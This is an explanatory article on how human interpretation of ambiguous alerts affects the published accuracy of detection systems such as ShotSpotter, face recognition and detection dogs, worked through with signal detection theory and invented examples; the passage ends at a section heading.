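# How human interpretation of ambiguous alerts changes the measured accuracy of detection systems

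## Targets, alerts, calls and the measures of accuracy

Many detection systems work in two steps. A machine searches a large stream of material, such as street noise, X-ray images or camera footage, and raises an alert when something resembles what its users want to find. A person then examines the alert and decides what triggered it. Gunshot detection, cancer screening, baggage inspection and police facial recognition can all work this way. The accuracy figures that vendors and public bodies publish often cover both steps, so they depend partly on how people interpret ambiguous alerts. If people start to interpret those alerts differently, the published accuracy can rise or fall even though the machine has not changed.

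A target is what the system is meant to find, such as a gunshot, a tumour or a wanted person. An alert is the machine's notice that a case may be a target. The reviewer is the person who reads the alert, and the call is the reviewer's decision to mark it confirmed, dismissed or unsure. Ground truth is whether the case really was a target. Verification is the check that establishes this, such as an identity check or a biopsy, and it must be independent of the machine and the reviewer. An alert is ambiguous if competent reviewers could reasonably make different calls from the available evidence.

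### One sound in Chicago

In 2020 microphones in Chicago recorded a loud, sharp sound for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system whose maker is now called SoundThinking. The algorithm classified the sound as a firecracker, with 98% confidence. A reviewer at the company listened to the recording and relabelled it a gunshot, the Associated Press reported in January 2023. Police and prosecutors used ShotSpotter data in charging Michael Williams with murder, and he spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The dismissal does not establish what made the sound. The company called the relabelling innocuous, saying that a reviewer had checked the audio and corrected the label within a minute, according to a press account that appears in a court filing, the *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022).

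The recorded disagreement is between a machine and a person, but two people could have disagreed about such a sound just as easily. Robert Maher, an authority on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are plainly gunfire, while with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) collects reports of sounds that resemble gunfire, from firecrackers, backfiring cars, nail guns, jackhammers, loud trucks and helicopters. Max heads the forensic science division of a public defender's office and writes as a critic of the product, but one of SoundThinking's own regular expert witnesses also considers classification difficult and called it the hardest part of the process.

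The NYPD's *ShotSpotter Impact and Use Policy* (2026) describes how New York currently handles a possible gunshot. When at least three sensors pick up a sharp bang, the system sends an alert to the company's review centre with the time, the location and a short audio clip. A reviewer studies the clip and makes the call, normally in under a minute. The company notifies the police only if the reviewer confirms the sound as gunfire. ShotSpotter's documents also call this notification an "alert", but their other term, "published incident", is less confusing. The police then send a patrol, and officers search the scene and log what they find. The sensors overwrite their audio after 24 hours, and the NYPD policy provides for longer storage only of "confirmed" gunfire, so there is soon little left to recheck if the reviewer dismissed the sound.

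The published accuracy figure depends on which errors police report. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned, put accuracy at 97.69% for 2019 to 2021. An alert counts as an error only when a police client reports a possible mistake and ShotSpotter's review upholds the report. Everything else counts as correct. If the Chicago sound was actually a firecracker, the alert would still count as correct unless the police reported the mistake and ShotSpotter agreed.

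### Four measures from one table

In an invented example, a machine examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are targets. It raises an alert on 90 of the targets and on 495 of the other cases. Each case either is or is not a target and either does or does not set off an alert, so the results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 (hits) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
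| No alert | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correct rejections) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of targets that the system detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system counts as detections, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of counted detections that are targets, here 90 out of 585, or 15.4%. The first two rates divide by column totals, and precision divides by the total of the top row. The base rate is the share of all cases that are targets, here 1%.

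It is easy to confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. In the example the first is 5% and the second is almost 85%. The two have different denominators, and the gap between them is large because non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1. Five percent of a very large group can swamp 90% of a small one. The general relation is:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

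With the example's numbers this gives 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 15.4% again. The same machine's precision would rise to 67% if it were installed where one case in ten is a target, and drop to 1.8% where one in a thousand is. Plain "accuracy", the share of all cases that the machine classifies correctly, is even less helpful. The machine scores 95% on that measure, but a broken machine that never raised an alert would score 99%.

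### Why developers and operators disagree

Shelley Cazares of the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017) to explain this gap to the managers who buy military and homeland security equipment. She imagines an air cargo scanner, much like the machine above, that catches 90 of 100 bombs and sounds a false alarm on 500 of 10,000 harmless items. The developer tests the scanner on items whose contents are already known and finds a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, which look good. The airport operator doesn't know the contents in advance and opens 590 boxes to find 90 bombs, so about 85% of the alarms the operator checks are false.

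Neither of them has made a mistake, but their disagreement matters because operators who get mostly false alarms respond slowly or stop responding. Cazares recalls a US warship off Bahrain in 1987 on which someone had switched off a radar warning system's audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed its warning of an incoming Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors died.

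Her advice to managers is to set requirements for both views and to estimate the base rate early. Low precision is no reason to scrap a device with an excellent hit rate and false alarm rate, since the threat may simply be rare. One remedy is to pass each alarm to a second, more discriminating device, a role that a human reviewer fills in many systems. She also suggests a cheap way to test, which is to run a trial in which half the items are threats, measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and then calculate precision using the base rate that operators will face. The last step matters because the example machine would show a precision of 94.7% in a half-and-half trial, which is correct for the trial but doesn't indicate its precision at the airport.

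The New York City police department's contract with ShotSpotter sets a performance target of 90%. It measures performance as published incidents divided by the sum of published incidents, missed shootings and shootings that the system or its reviewers wrongly dismissed. This resembles a hit rate, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* pointed out that the formula ignores false alarms. False alarms actually raise the score, because every published incident counts as a success whether or not anyone fired a gun. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 published incidents, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, which gives a score of 78%. Publishing another 100 false alarms that month would have raised it to 87%.

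By the developer's measure, the system was more than 90% accurate in every borough in the first half of 2023. The auditors then checked how often officers had confirmed a shooting in June of that year, and found that they had done so in 122 of 940 published incidents, or 13%. The police department, which operates the system, defended the developer's measure. It told the New York City Comptroller that confirmed shootings are the wrong measure because the log records only what officers find on the first visit, and because the system is valuable for making responses faster and better located. ASIS International reported that a company spokesperson responded to the audit by repeating the 97% accuracy figure.

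Another difficulty with the developer's view is that the false alarm rate requires a count of non-targets, which some systems don't have. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs. The number of places without a bomb depends on whether one divides the road into metres or centimetres. For such systems, engineers usually report false alarms per hour or per kilometre, but confusingly they often call that number the "false alarm rate" too. Gunshot detectors have the same problem, because a night of city noise can't be divided into a fixed number of non-gunshots. A gunshot detector can have a hit rate and a precision, but its false alarm rate is undefined until somebody decides what counts as one case.

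### Threshold and discrimination

A machine can raise its hit rate just by issuing more alerts, without getting any better at telling targets from non-targets. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and electronic communications in the 1950s, provides a way to tell whether a higher hit rate reflects better detection or only more alerts.

Suppose that each case gets a single score, which is higher the more the case resembles a target. Gunshots tend to score high and slamming doors low, but a nearby firecracker may score higher than a distant gunshot. If one plots how often each score occurs, targets and non-targets form two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the target curve further to the right. The threshold is the score above which the machine raises an alert. The hit rate is the share of targets that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets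 that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it lowers them. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, which does not change when the threshold moves.

The standard measure of that distance is d′ ("d-prime"). Let both curves be normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with the non-targets centred on 0 and the targets on d′, and let the threshold sit at c. Write z(p) for the function that turns a share p into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then z(false alarm rate) = −c and z(hit rate) = d′ − c. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

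d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For the example machine, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.93. A d′ of zero means the curves coincide and the machine does no better than chance. The next table shows results at different thresholds, with d′ held at 2.93 and the same 100 targets among 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts on targets | Alerts on non-targets | Precision |
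|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 95% | 10% | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Stricter | 80% | 1.9% | 80 | 184 | 30% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.17% | 50 | 17 | 75% |

Precision ranges from 9% to 75% across the four rows, but the machine's ability to tell targets from non-targets is the same in each. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the four rows are four points on one such curve. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and better discrimination bows the curve towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero. The calculations assume bell curves of equal width, which real data seldom fit. The very strict row depends most on that assumption because it uses the far tail of the non-target curve.

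Outside the laboratory, it takes care to tell whether a detector's threshold or its discrimination has changed. San José's police tested a gunshot detector in 2023 with a confidence threshold of 85% and later 90%, and a member of the department listened to each clip to judge whether the alert was right. The City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) lists 67 real gunshots, 42 false alarms and 20 unknowns before a recalibration in July, and 115 real gunshots, 9 false alarms and 17 unknowns after it. A stricter threshold could explain the drop in false alarms but not the rise in real detections, because it cannot add detections on the same sounds. So either the recalibration improved discrimination or the sounds were different. The second period was about six weeks longer, and the first included the Fourth of July fireworks. The city could not count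 the gunshots that the detector missed, so it has no hit rate and cannot place either period on an ROC curve.

Reviewers have thresholds too. ShotSpotter's internal guidance, which the Associated Press obtained, lists "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind" among the factors to weigh, which on paper is a very strict threshold. But outside experts warned that the one-minute limit could push reviewers to call a gunshot on weak evidence. If two reviewers hear equally well but one requires more evidence than the other, they will disagree on exactly those sounds whose evidence falls between their thresholds.

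### Three sources of ambiguity

Weak evidence is the most familiar reason for an ambiguous alert. The case falls where the two curves overlap, and nothing in the clip or image is enough to decide it. City sound is especially prone to this because, as Max explains, buildings and traffic bend and bounce the sound waves before they reach a microphone. ShotSpotter publishes some of these unclear incidents as "probable gunfire" instead of "single gunshot" or "multiple gunshots". Better recordings or more sensors would reduce this kind of ambiguity.

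When a category is vague, reviewers may agree on every physical fact and still differ over whether a case is a target. New York's contract for gunshot detection covers only outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire inside the coverage area, from standard commercially available rounds above .25 calibre, and requires the system to place the shot within 25 metres. An indoor shot that the system ignores is therefore not a miss, though a resident would probably consider it a target. Edgeworth Analytics counts a real shot that the system places 40 metres away as an error. Redrafting such a definition can change measured accuracy a good deal, and if nobody has written one down, each reviewer has to supply their own.

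The remaining source is truth that nobody can check, even when the evidence is fairly strong and the definition is clear. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, the police file on ShotSpotter is called the "Ground Truth Tracking Workbook". It has fields for shell casings, witnesses, victims and arrests, but none for whether gunfire was confirmed. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, found that officers could not confirm a gunshot or other crime for most of the published incidents. When officers find an empty street, the sound may have been a firecracker, or a real shot that hit nothing, fired by someone who picked up the casing or used a revolver, which does not eject casings. Gettleman and Kendall concluded that they could not assess the system's accuracy at all, which seems right.

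In June 2023, New York officers confirmed 122 incidents, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not settle the other 771. Their records are consistent with a precision for the published incidents anywhere from 13%, if all 771 were false alarms, to 95%, if all were real shots. San José avoided most of this uncertainty by treating a police listener's opinion of the clip as the truth, but that listener was reviewing the same recording as the first reviewer and could make the same mistake.

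### The example with a reviewer's calls

The invented example now needs its second step. A reviewer examines the machine's 585 alerts and makes one of three calls on each.

| | Targets | Non-targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, reviewer confirms | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Alert, reviewer is unsure | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Alert, reviewer dismisses | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| All alerts | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
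| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In the example, unlike in Fayetteville and New York, the ground truth of every case is known, including the cases that nobody could call. The machine's hit rate of 90%, false alarm rate of 5% and precision of 15.4% stay the same whatever the reviewer does. The figures for machine and reviewer together depend on the reviewer's calls and on the rule for counting the 170 unsure ones, which make up 29% of all alerts and include a fifth of all targets.

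## The reviewer as a second detector

If only confirmed alerts count as detections, an unsure call has the same effect as a dismissal, and the published figures describe the machine and the reviewer as two detectors in series. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to such pairs. They were considering automated factories, airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an alarm prompts an operator to check the evidence and decide whether the machine is right. In their model, the machine and the operator each receive a noisy version of the evidence, and their errors partly coincide.

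### Multiplying the rates

A target has to get through both stages. The machine must raise an alert on it, and the reviewer must then confirm the alert. A false alarm has to get through the same two stages, so the rates multiply:

system hit rate = machine's hit rate × share of alerted targets that the reviewer confirms

system false alarm rate = machine's false alarm rate × share of alerted non-targets that the reviewer confirms

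In the invented example, the reviewer confirms 60 of the 90 alerted targets (66.7%) and 45 of the 495 alerted non-targets (9.1%). The system's hit rate is therefore 0.90 × 0.667, or 60%, and its false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.091, or 0.45%. Precision rises from 15.4% to 57.1%, since 60 of the 105 confirmed alerts are targets.

Neither multiplier can exceed 1, so a reviewer who sees only alerts can lower both rates but can't raise either. Precision is easier to follow as odds. Before review, the alerts contain 90 targets and 495 non-targets, or odds of 0.18 to 1. The reviewer is 7.3 times as likely to confirm a target as a non-target, which raises the odds to 1.33 to 1, or 60 to 45. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each alert would halve the hit rate and leave precision at 15.4%. Any reviewer who is even slightly more likely to confirm a target than a non-target will raise precision, so an increase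 after review shows only that the reviewer did better than chance.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, apply the same multiplication to a simulated security centre. Their machine detects 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless events. They assume an analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. If the analyst reviews every alert, the system detects 88.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. They conclude that acting on some alerts automatically is better for detection than reviewing them all. This follows from the arithmetic, because an analyst who can dismiss alerts will sometimes dismiss a real one.

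The reviewer's rates in these formulas apply only to cases that set off an alert, so testing reviewers on random street recordings would give the wrong rates. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of random city noises, applying that rate to the 495 alerts would predict 5 false alarms, when the true number is 45. The alerts are the noises that most resemble gunfire, and a firecracker that sets off the machine may well fool the reviewer too. This is why the overlap of errors in Sorkin and Woods's model matters.

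### Reviewers who also see cases without alerts

Some reviewers also look where the machine raised no alert, as a radiologist does who reads the whole X-ray and not just the marked spots. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the formula for this arrangement:

system hit rate = machine's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate after an alert + (1 − machine's hit rate) × reviewer's hit rate without an alert

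The formula for the false alarm rate is the same, with false alarm rates in place of hit rates. The system's hit rate can now exceed the machine's, but the reviewer also has many more non-targets to judge and can wrongly mark some of them. Suppose the reviewer in the example checks the 9,415 cases without alerts, finds 5 of the 10 missed targets and wrongly marks 0.5% of the non-targets, which is 47 cases. The system then has 65 hits and 92 false alarms. Its hit rate rises from 60% to 65%, but its precision falls from 57% to 41%.

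The relabelled Chicago sound fits this second formula better than the first. A reviewer who can overrule the machine in that direction can add detections as well as remove them, and some of the added detections may be false.

### Comparing review with a stricter threshold

The reviewer raises precision from 15.4% to 57.1% without improving discrimination between targets and non-targets. In fact, d′ falls slightly, from 2.93 for the machine alone to z(0.60) − z(0.00455), or 2.86, for the machine and reviewer together. The last row of the table shows how the machine would perform without a reviewer if its threshold were raised until it detected only 60 targets, assuming that target and non-target scores follow bell curves of equal width.

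| | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 495 | 90% | 15.4% | 2.93 |
| Machine and reviewer | 60 | 45 | 60% | 57.1% | 2.86 |
| Machine alone, stricter threshold | 60 | 37 | 60% | 62% | 2.93 |

The stricter machine does slightly better than the reviewed one, and nobody has to listen to 585 clips. The machine's score already ranks the alerts, and keeping only the highest-scoring ones would retain 60 of the 90 targets and 37 of the 495 non-targets. The reviewer is clearly not guessing, but adds discrimination only by ranking the alerts better than the score does. The small gap in d′ is not evidence that review does harm, because with only 100 targets, chance could easily move either value by 0.2.

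Review can improve discrimination, as it does in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation because they assume a very good analyst. Their figures imply that review raises d′ from about 3.2 to 3.65. At their base rate of 2%, precision rises from 12% to 72%. Precision also rises sharply in the invented example, where discrimination doesn't improve, so a buyer can't tell from a published rise in precision whether a system's reviewer improves discrimination.

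### Setting the two thresholds together

Designers usually choose the alarm threshold at which the machine performs best on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold isn't the best one for the machine and its operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their combined performance.

The invented example can illustrate this if the reviewer's errors are assumed to be independent of the machine's. The reviewer confirms 66.7% of the targets and 9.1% of the false alarms that arrive, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.77. At present the machine is lenient, alerting on 90% of targets, and the reviewer is strict. If they swapped these hit rates, the machine would alert on 66.7% of targets and raise 62 false alarms, and the reviewer would confirm 90% of the targets and 31% of the false alarms that arrived. The pair would still detect 60 targets, but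 with about 20 false alarms instead of 45, even though neither had become better at the task.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, though. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, in effect tested it with face recognition. They took photographs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers without revealing the algorithms' decisions. The false matches came from three bands of security settings. In the loosest band, the thresholds let through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people, and the strictest band went down to one in a million. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same.

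The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings. Faces similar enough to pass a strict threshold evidently look similar to people too. The experimenters picked the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so the test overrepresented hard cases, and it used only 39 different pairs. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer's confirmation rate at one machine threshold doesn't apply at another. In the example, the 62 false alarms left by the tightened machine would be the hardest of the original 495 to reject, and the relaxed reviewer would probably confirm more than 31% of them.

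The volunteers' success also varied between algorithms of comparable accuracy. A buyer who compares only the algorithms' standalone error rates may therefore choose the one that produces worse results with a human reviewer.

### Information that the machine lacks

Defenders of human review can object that a stricter threshold is the wrong comparison, because people use evidence that the machine ignores. Edakoth and colleagues give the example of scars, marks and tattoos, which a person may notice and a face recognition algorithm may leave out. Defenders can also object that the figure of 37 false alarms is a prediction based on bell curves, while real scores may include a clump of non-targets, such as nearby firecrackers, that score as high as any gunshot. No threshold would remove those without removing the gunshots too. If the stricter threshold actually left 100 false alarms beside its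 60 hits, a reviewer who left only 45 would have improved discrimination a great deal.

Both objections are sound, so a d′ of 2.86 doesn't prove that the reviewer adds nothing. But they don't make precision any better as evidence, and they leave open how much of the reviewer's extra information the procedure keeps. If the reviewer's evidence is independent, and if the machine and reviewer could combine their full evidence instead of requiring a yes from each, the best possible d′ would be the square root of 2.93² + 1.77², or 3.42, with about 8 false alarms beside the 60 hits. Most of this potential gain is lost when the machine's score is reduced to an alert and the reviewer's judgement to a yes or no.

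People also tend to combine evidence badly. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with the colours in a ratio of 52 to 48. Participants had help from an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven models of how two judges might pool their opinions, ranging from the statistical ideal to settling disagreements by a coin toss. The participants' discrimination came closest to the two least efficient models. Meyer (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated that a user and a yes-or-no aid together often do little better than the better of the two could alone.

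The comparison also depends on how many genuine matches a stricter threshold rejects. The four face recognition algorithms rejected at most 1% of genuine matches at every setting that Edakoth and colleagues considered. On such good, passport-style photographs, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts false matches a thousandfold and loses almost no genuine ones, which a reviewer would struggle to equal. With poor images, the stricter threshold would reject more genuine matches, leaving more room for a person to help.

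An evaluator can test whether review adds discrimination in a particular system by using a large set of alerts with known ground truth and the machine's score for each. The evaluator raises the threshold on those scores until the machine alone retains as many targets as the reviewer confirmed, then counts the remaining false alarms. If the machine retains clearly more false alarms than the reviewer did, review has added discrimination. If the numbers are about equal, review has had the same effect as a stricter threshold. The test doesn't require a count of the targets the machine missed, because both selections come from the same alerts. San José couldn't count its missed gunshots, but it could have run this test if it had had the scores and better ground truth than a listener's opinion.

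### Compliance, reliance and the "cry wolf" effect

So far the reviewer's confirmation rates have been fixed. Aljumaily and colleagues also treat them as fixed, and list this as a limitation of their model. Real reviewers may change their behaviour in response to the machine. Designers tend to set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything dangerous, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Reviewers may then respond slowly or not at all, as Cazares warned. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links it to a loss of trust.

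Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two kinds of dependence on an alarm: compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms would probably reduce compliance, and misses would probably reduce reliance. If reviewers see only alerts, a loss of compliance directly changes the published figures. Reliance matters if reviewers can also search beyond the alerts.

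Lower compliance can mean that a reviewer has raised their threshold and demands more evidence, or that they dismiss some alerts unread. Dismissing a random third of the alerts unread would reduce the example's 60 hits to 40 and its 45 false alarms to 30. Precision would stay at 57.1%, so someone tracking only precision would not notice the neglect.

It can be rational for a reviewer to require more evidence before confirming alerts from a machine that is often wrong. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the most accurate policy is to confirm an alert only when the reviewer's evidence favours a target by more than the odds against one. For the example's alerts those odds are 495 to 90, so the evidence should be more than 5.5 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. If half the alerts were targets, any evidence favouring a target would be enough. Bartlett and McCarley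 report that people in earlier experiments moved their thresholds in the right direction after an aid's judgement, but by less than this rule requires.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the two kinds of dependence on 32 students. The students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a difficult gauge for failures, which occurred in half of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

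False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Average d′ was 3.03 with no alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the alarm that sounded falsely, so students with the false-alarm system did worse than students with no alarm. They confirmed 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones, and took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. They also relied less on the alarm's silence. It never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent, but they steered worse during the silences than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

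The formula for reviewers who also see cases without alerts fits these results quite well. For the alarm prone to false alarms, it gives a hit rate of 93%, a false alarm rate of about 30% and a d′ of 2.0, which is close to the reported average. The alarm prone to misses had a hit rate of 20% on its own, but the students found 95% of the failures it missed, which raised the joint hit rate to 96%. The experiment is weaker evidence about thresholds. Dixon and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the students' own thresholds, but with about eight people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference.

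A similar experiment produced nearly the opposite result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a steering task and a traffic display with an imperfect collision alarm. For 12 pilots, the alarm made about 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. For another 12, it had a lower threshold and made about 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group discriminated much better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and also steered better, although their alarm was hardly more discriminating than the first group's. Wickens and Colcombe suggested that these pilots waited longer before responding and so had more time to judge, but overall response times did not differ significantly, and they said they couldn't fully explain the gain. About 70% of the second group's alerts were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warned against assuming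 the same benefit where most alerts are false.

Results from driving experiments are also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings, and the paper cites earlier simulator studies on both sides. Overall, the studies suggest that false alarms can reduce compliance, but that the size of the effect depends on the task, how easily people can check the evidence, and how unreliable the alarm is.

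### Intrusion alerts and a misleading fall in precision

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) comes closer to the work of a reviewer who judges one alert after another. Roden and Layman (2020) describe its alarms in *Cry Wolf* and modelled them on real ones at a North Carolina university. Each concerned an account used from two distant cities within a short time, which might mean a stolen password or just a traveller's phone. Participants decided whether to pass each alarm on to a senior analyst. Half of the 50 alarms were false for 25 participants, and 43 (86%) were false for the other 26. The paper's "false alarm rates" are shares of alerts, like the airport operator's 85%. Nobody told the participants the share or whether their answers were right.

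Median precision was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, and the second group took about 40% longer. The median hit rates, 83% and 86%, did not differ significantly. The experimenters saw the lower precision as support for their hypothesis that false alarms impair analysts. One explanation they suggested was that the second group escalated more false alarms to avoid missing a threat.

The smaller share of true alarms is enough to explain the fall in precision. On average, the first group recognised 78% of the true alarms and answered 75% of all alarms correctly, which implies that it wrongly passed on about 28% of the false ones. With 7 true and 43 false alarms, the same two rates would give a precision of 31%, almost exactly the second group's median. The second group's own averages imply that it passed on about 23% of the false alarms, a slightly smaller share than the first group,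 but more in total because it saw more of them. If anything, the averages hint at a slightly stricter threshold, since the mean hit rate was also lower, at 69%, but that difference could be chance. The equal-cost rule would have required evidence about six times as strong as in the first group, and any shift in the participants' threshold was far smaller than that.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. A better machine may therefore improve the whole system by less than its own test results suggest. Thresholds can shift in automated reviewers too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models that checked other models' work missed 1.4% of flawed items when they had no record of how the work was done. With a detailed record they missed none, but their false alarm rate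 rose from 39% to 60%.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models two reasons why people might respond less to a machine. They may see too many positive predictions, or too many wrong ones. People can react to the number of positive predictions without knowing whether they were right, so this could affect reviewers even in a place like Fayetteville, where officers could rarely establish what had made the sound. A reviewer there might become less responsive on a busy night even if the machine was no less accurate than usual.

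## How expectation shapes the reading of a doubtful signal

Reviewers also respond to what they believe before an alert arrives. Someone who has just heard about a shooting on a certain street will probably listen differently to the next bang from that street. An expectation effect is a change in a reviewer's judgment caused by such a belief rather than by the signal. The effect can be largest when the alert is ambiguous, because a clear signal leaves less to interpret. A machine's suggestion can also create an expectation, though the best-known experiment on expectation effects used dogs.

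### Cueing and reading

In a detection-dog team, the dog takes the place of the machine. Trainers teach it to sit, scratch or bark when it smells a target, such as drugs or explosives. That response is the alert, and the handler's announcement of it is the call, although researchers often use "alert" for both. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explosive detection canines in the field* that the handler's call determines the outcome in practice.

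Expectation can influence the call by changing what the dog does. Handlers and courts call this cueing. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) defines it as a conscious or unconscious signal, from the handler or someone else nearby, that leads the dog to perform its trained behaviour. Papet, who has trained and tested dog teams, found that handlers could cue a dog by staring at a possible hiding place, tapping a surface repeatedly, tightening the leash or standing still. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer sums by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to tiny, unintended movements by its trainer and onlookers.

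Expectation can also change how people read an animal's behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, note that Clever Hans's audiences were willing to interpret what they saw to fit their expectations. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case in which a trooper testified that his dog had alerted by sniffing harder around parts of a car. He admitted that the behaviour was subtle and that perhaps only someone who knew the dog would recognise it. The dog never scratched, its trained response to drugs, and the court did not accept the sniffing as a positive sign. Handlers in *Insights from the field* regarded such judgement calls as a normal part of the work.

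A handler who reads doubtful behaviour as an alert wherever they expect a target has lowered their threshold for those places. A handler who cues the dog changes its behaviour, so even a neutral observer watching the dog would misjudge whether a target was there. A microphone can't be cued, so expectation can affect only how people interpret its output. But an operator who can steer a camera, or choose which photograph to submit for a search, has some power to change the signal.

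### When a tip should change the call

It isn't always a mistake to use prior information. Suppose a dog gives its full alert at 90% of cars that contain drugs and at 10% of cars that don't, so a full alert is nine times as likely at a car with drugs. A doubtful sign, such as a sharp turn of the head, is three times as likely. One car in 100 contains drugs, but half of the cars that police receive a tip about do. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the search by nine or by three, which gives these chances that the car contains drugs:

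| | No tip (odds of 1 to 99) | Tip (odds of 1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 8.3% | 90% |
| Turn of the head | 2.9% | 75% |

A handler deciding whether to search a car should take the tip into account, because the doubtful sign at the car with a tip is much better grounds for a search than the full alert at the car without one.

Calls that depend on tips are worthless as a measurement of the dog, though. A dog with no sense of smell would have a recorded precision of 50% if its handler called an alert at every car with a tip and at no others, because half of those calls would be right. The working dog has a precision of 8.3% if its handler gets no tips and calls only full alerts, so anyone comparing the two records would choose the dog that can't smell.

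An officer can also count the tip twice. If the tip leads the handler to report a turn of the head as a full alert, an officer who knows about the tip will put the chance of drugs at 90% when it should be 75%. If the handler would have called an alert whatever the dog did, the call adds no evidence and the chance is still 50%. Ensminger and Papet similarly point out that a dog that has picked up its handler's hunch provides no independent support for it.

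Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, told NPR that officers mainly use dogs to confirm what they already suspect, and that they get an alert about 99% of the time. If 70 of every 100 cars they suspected contained drugs, the dogs must have alerted at 29 or more of the other 30, so an alert would hardly change the odds that a car contained drugs. Handlers reply that a dog can smell drugs that are no longer in the car. An Arizona trial court considered that explanation for a dog that alerted at nearly every car. It reasoned that if virtually all of those cars did contain drugs or smell of them, police hardly needed a dog except to narrow down where the drugs were.

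Police who want to know how often their searches find drugs can reasonably measure the whole procedure, including tips. But the result then depends on their informants as much as their dogs, so it won't apply to a force with worse tips.

### Eighteen dog teams and no scent

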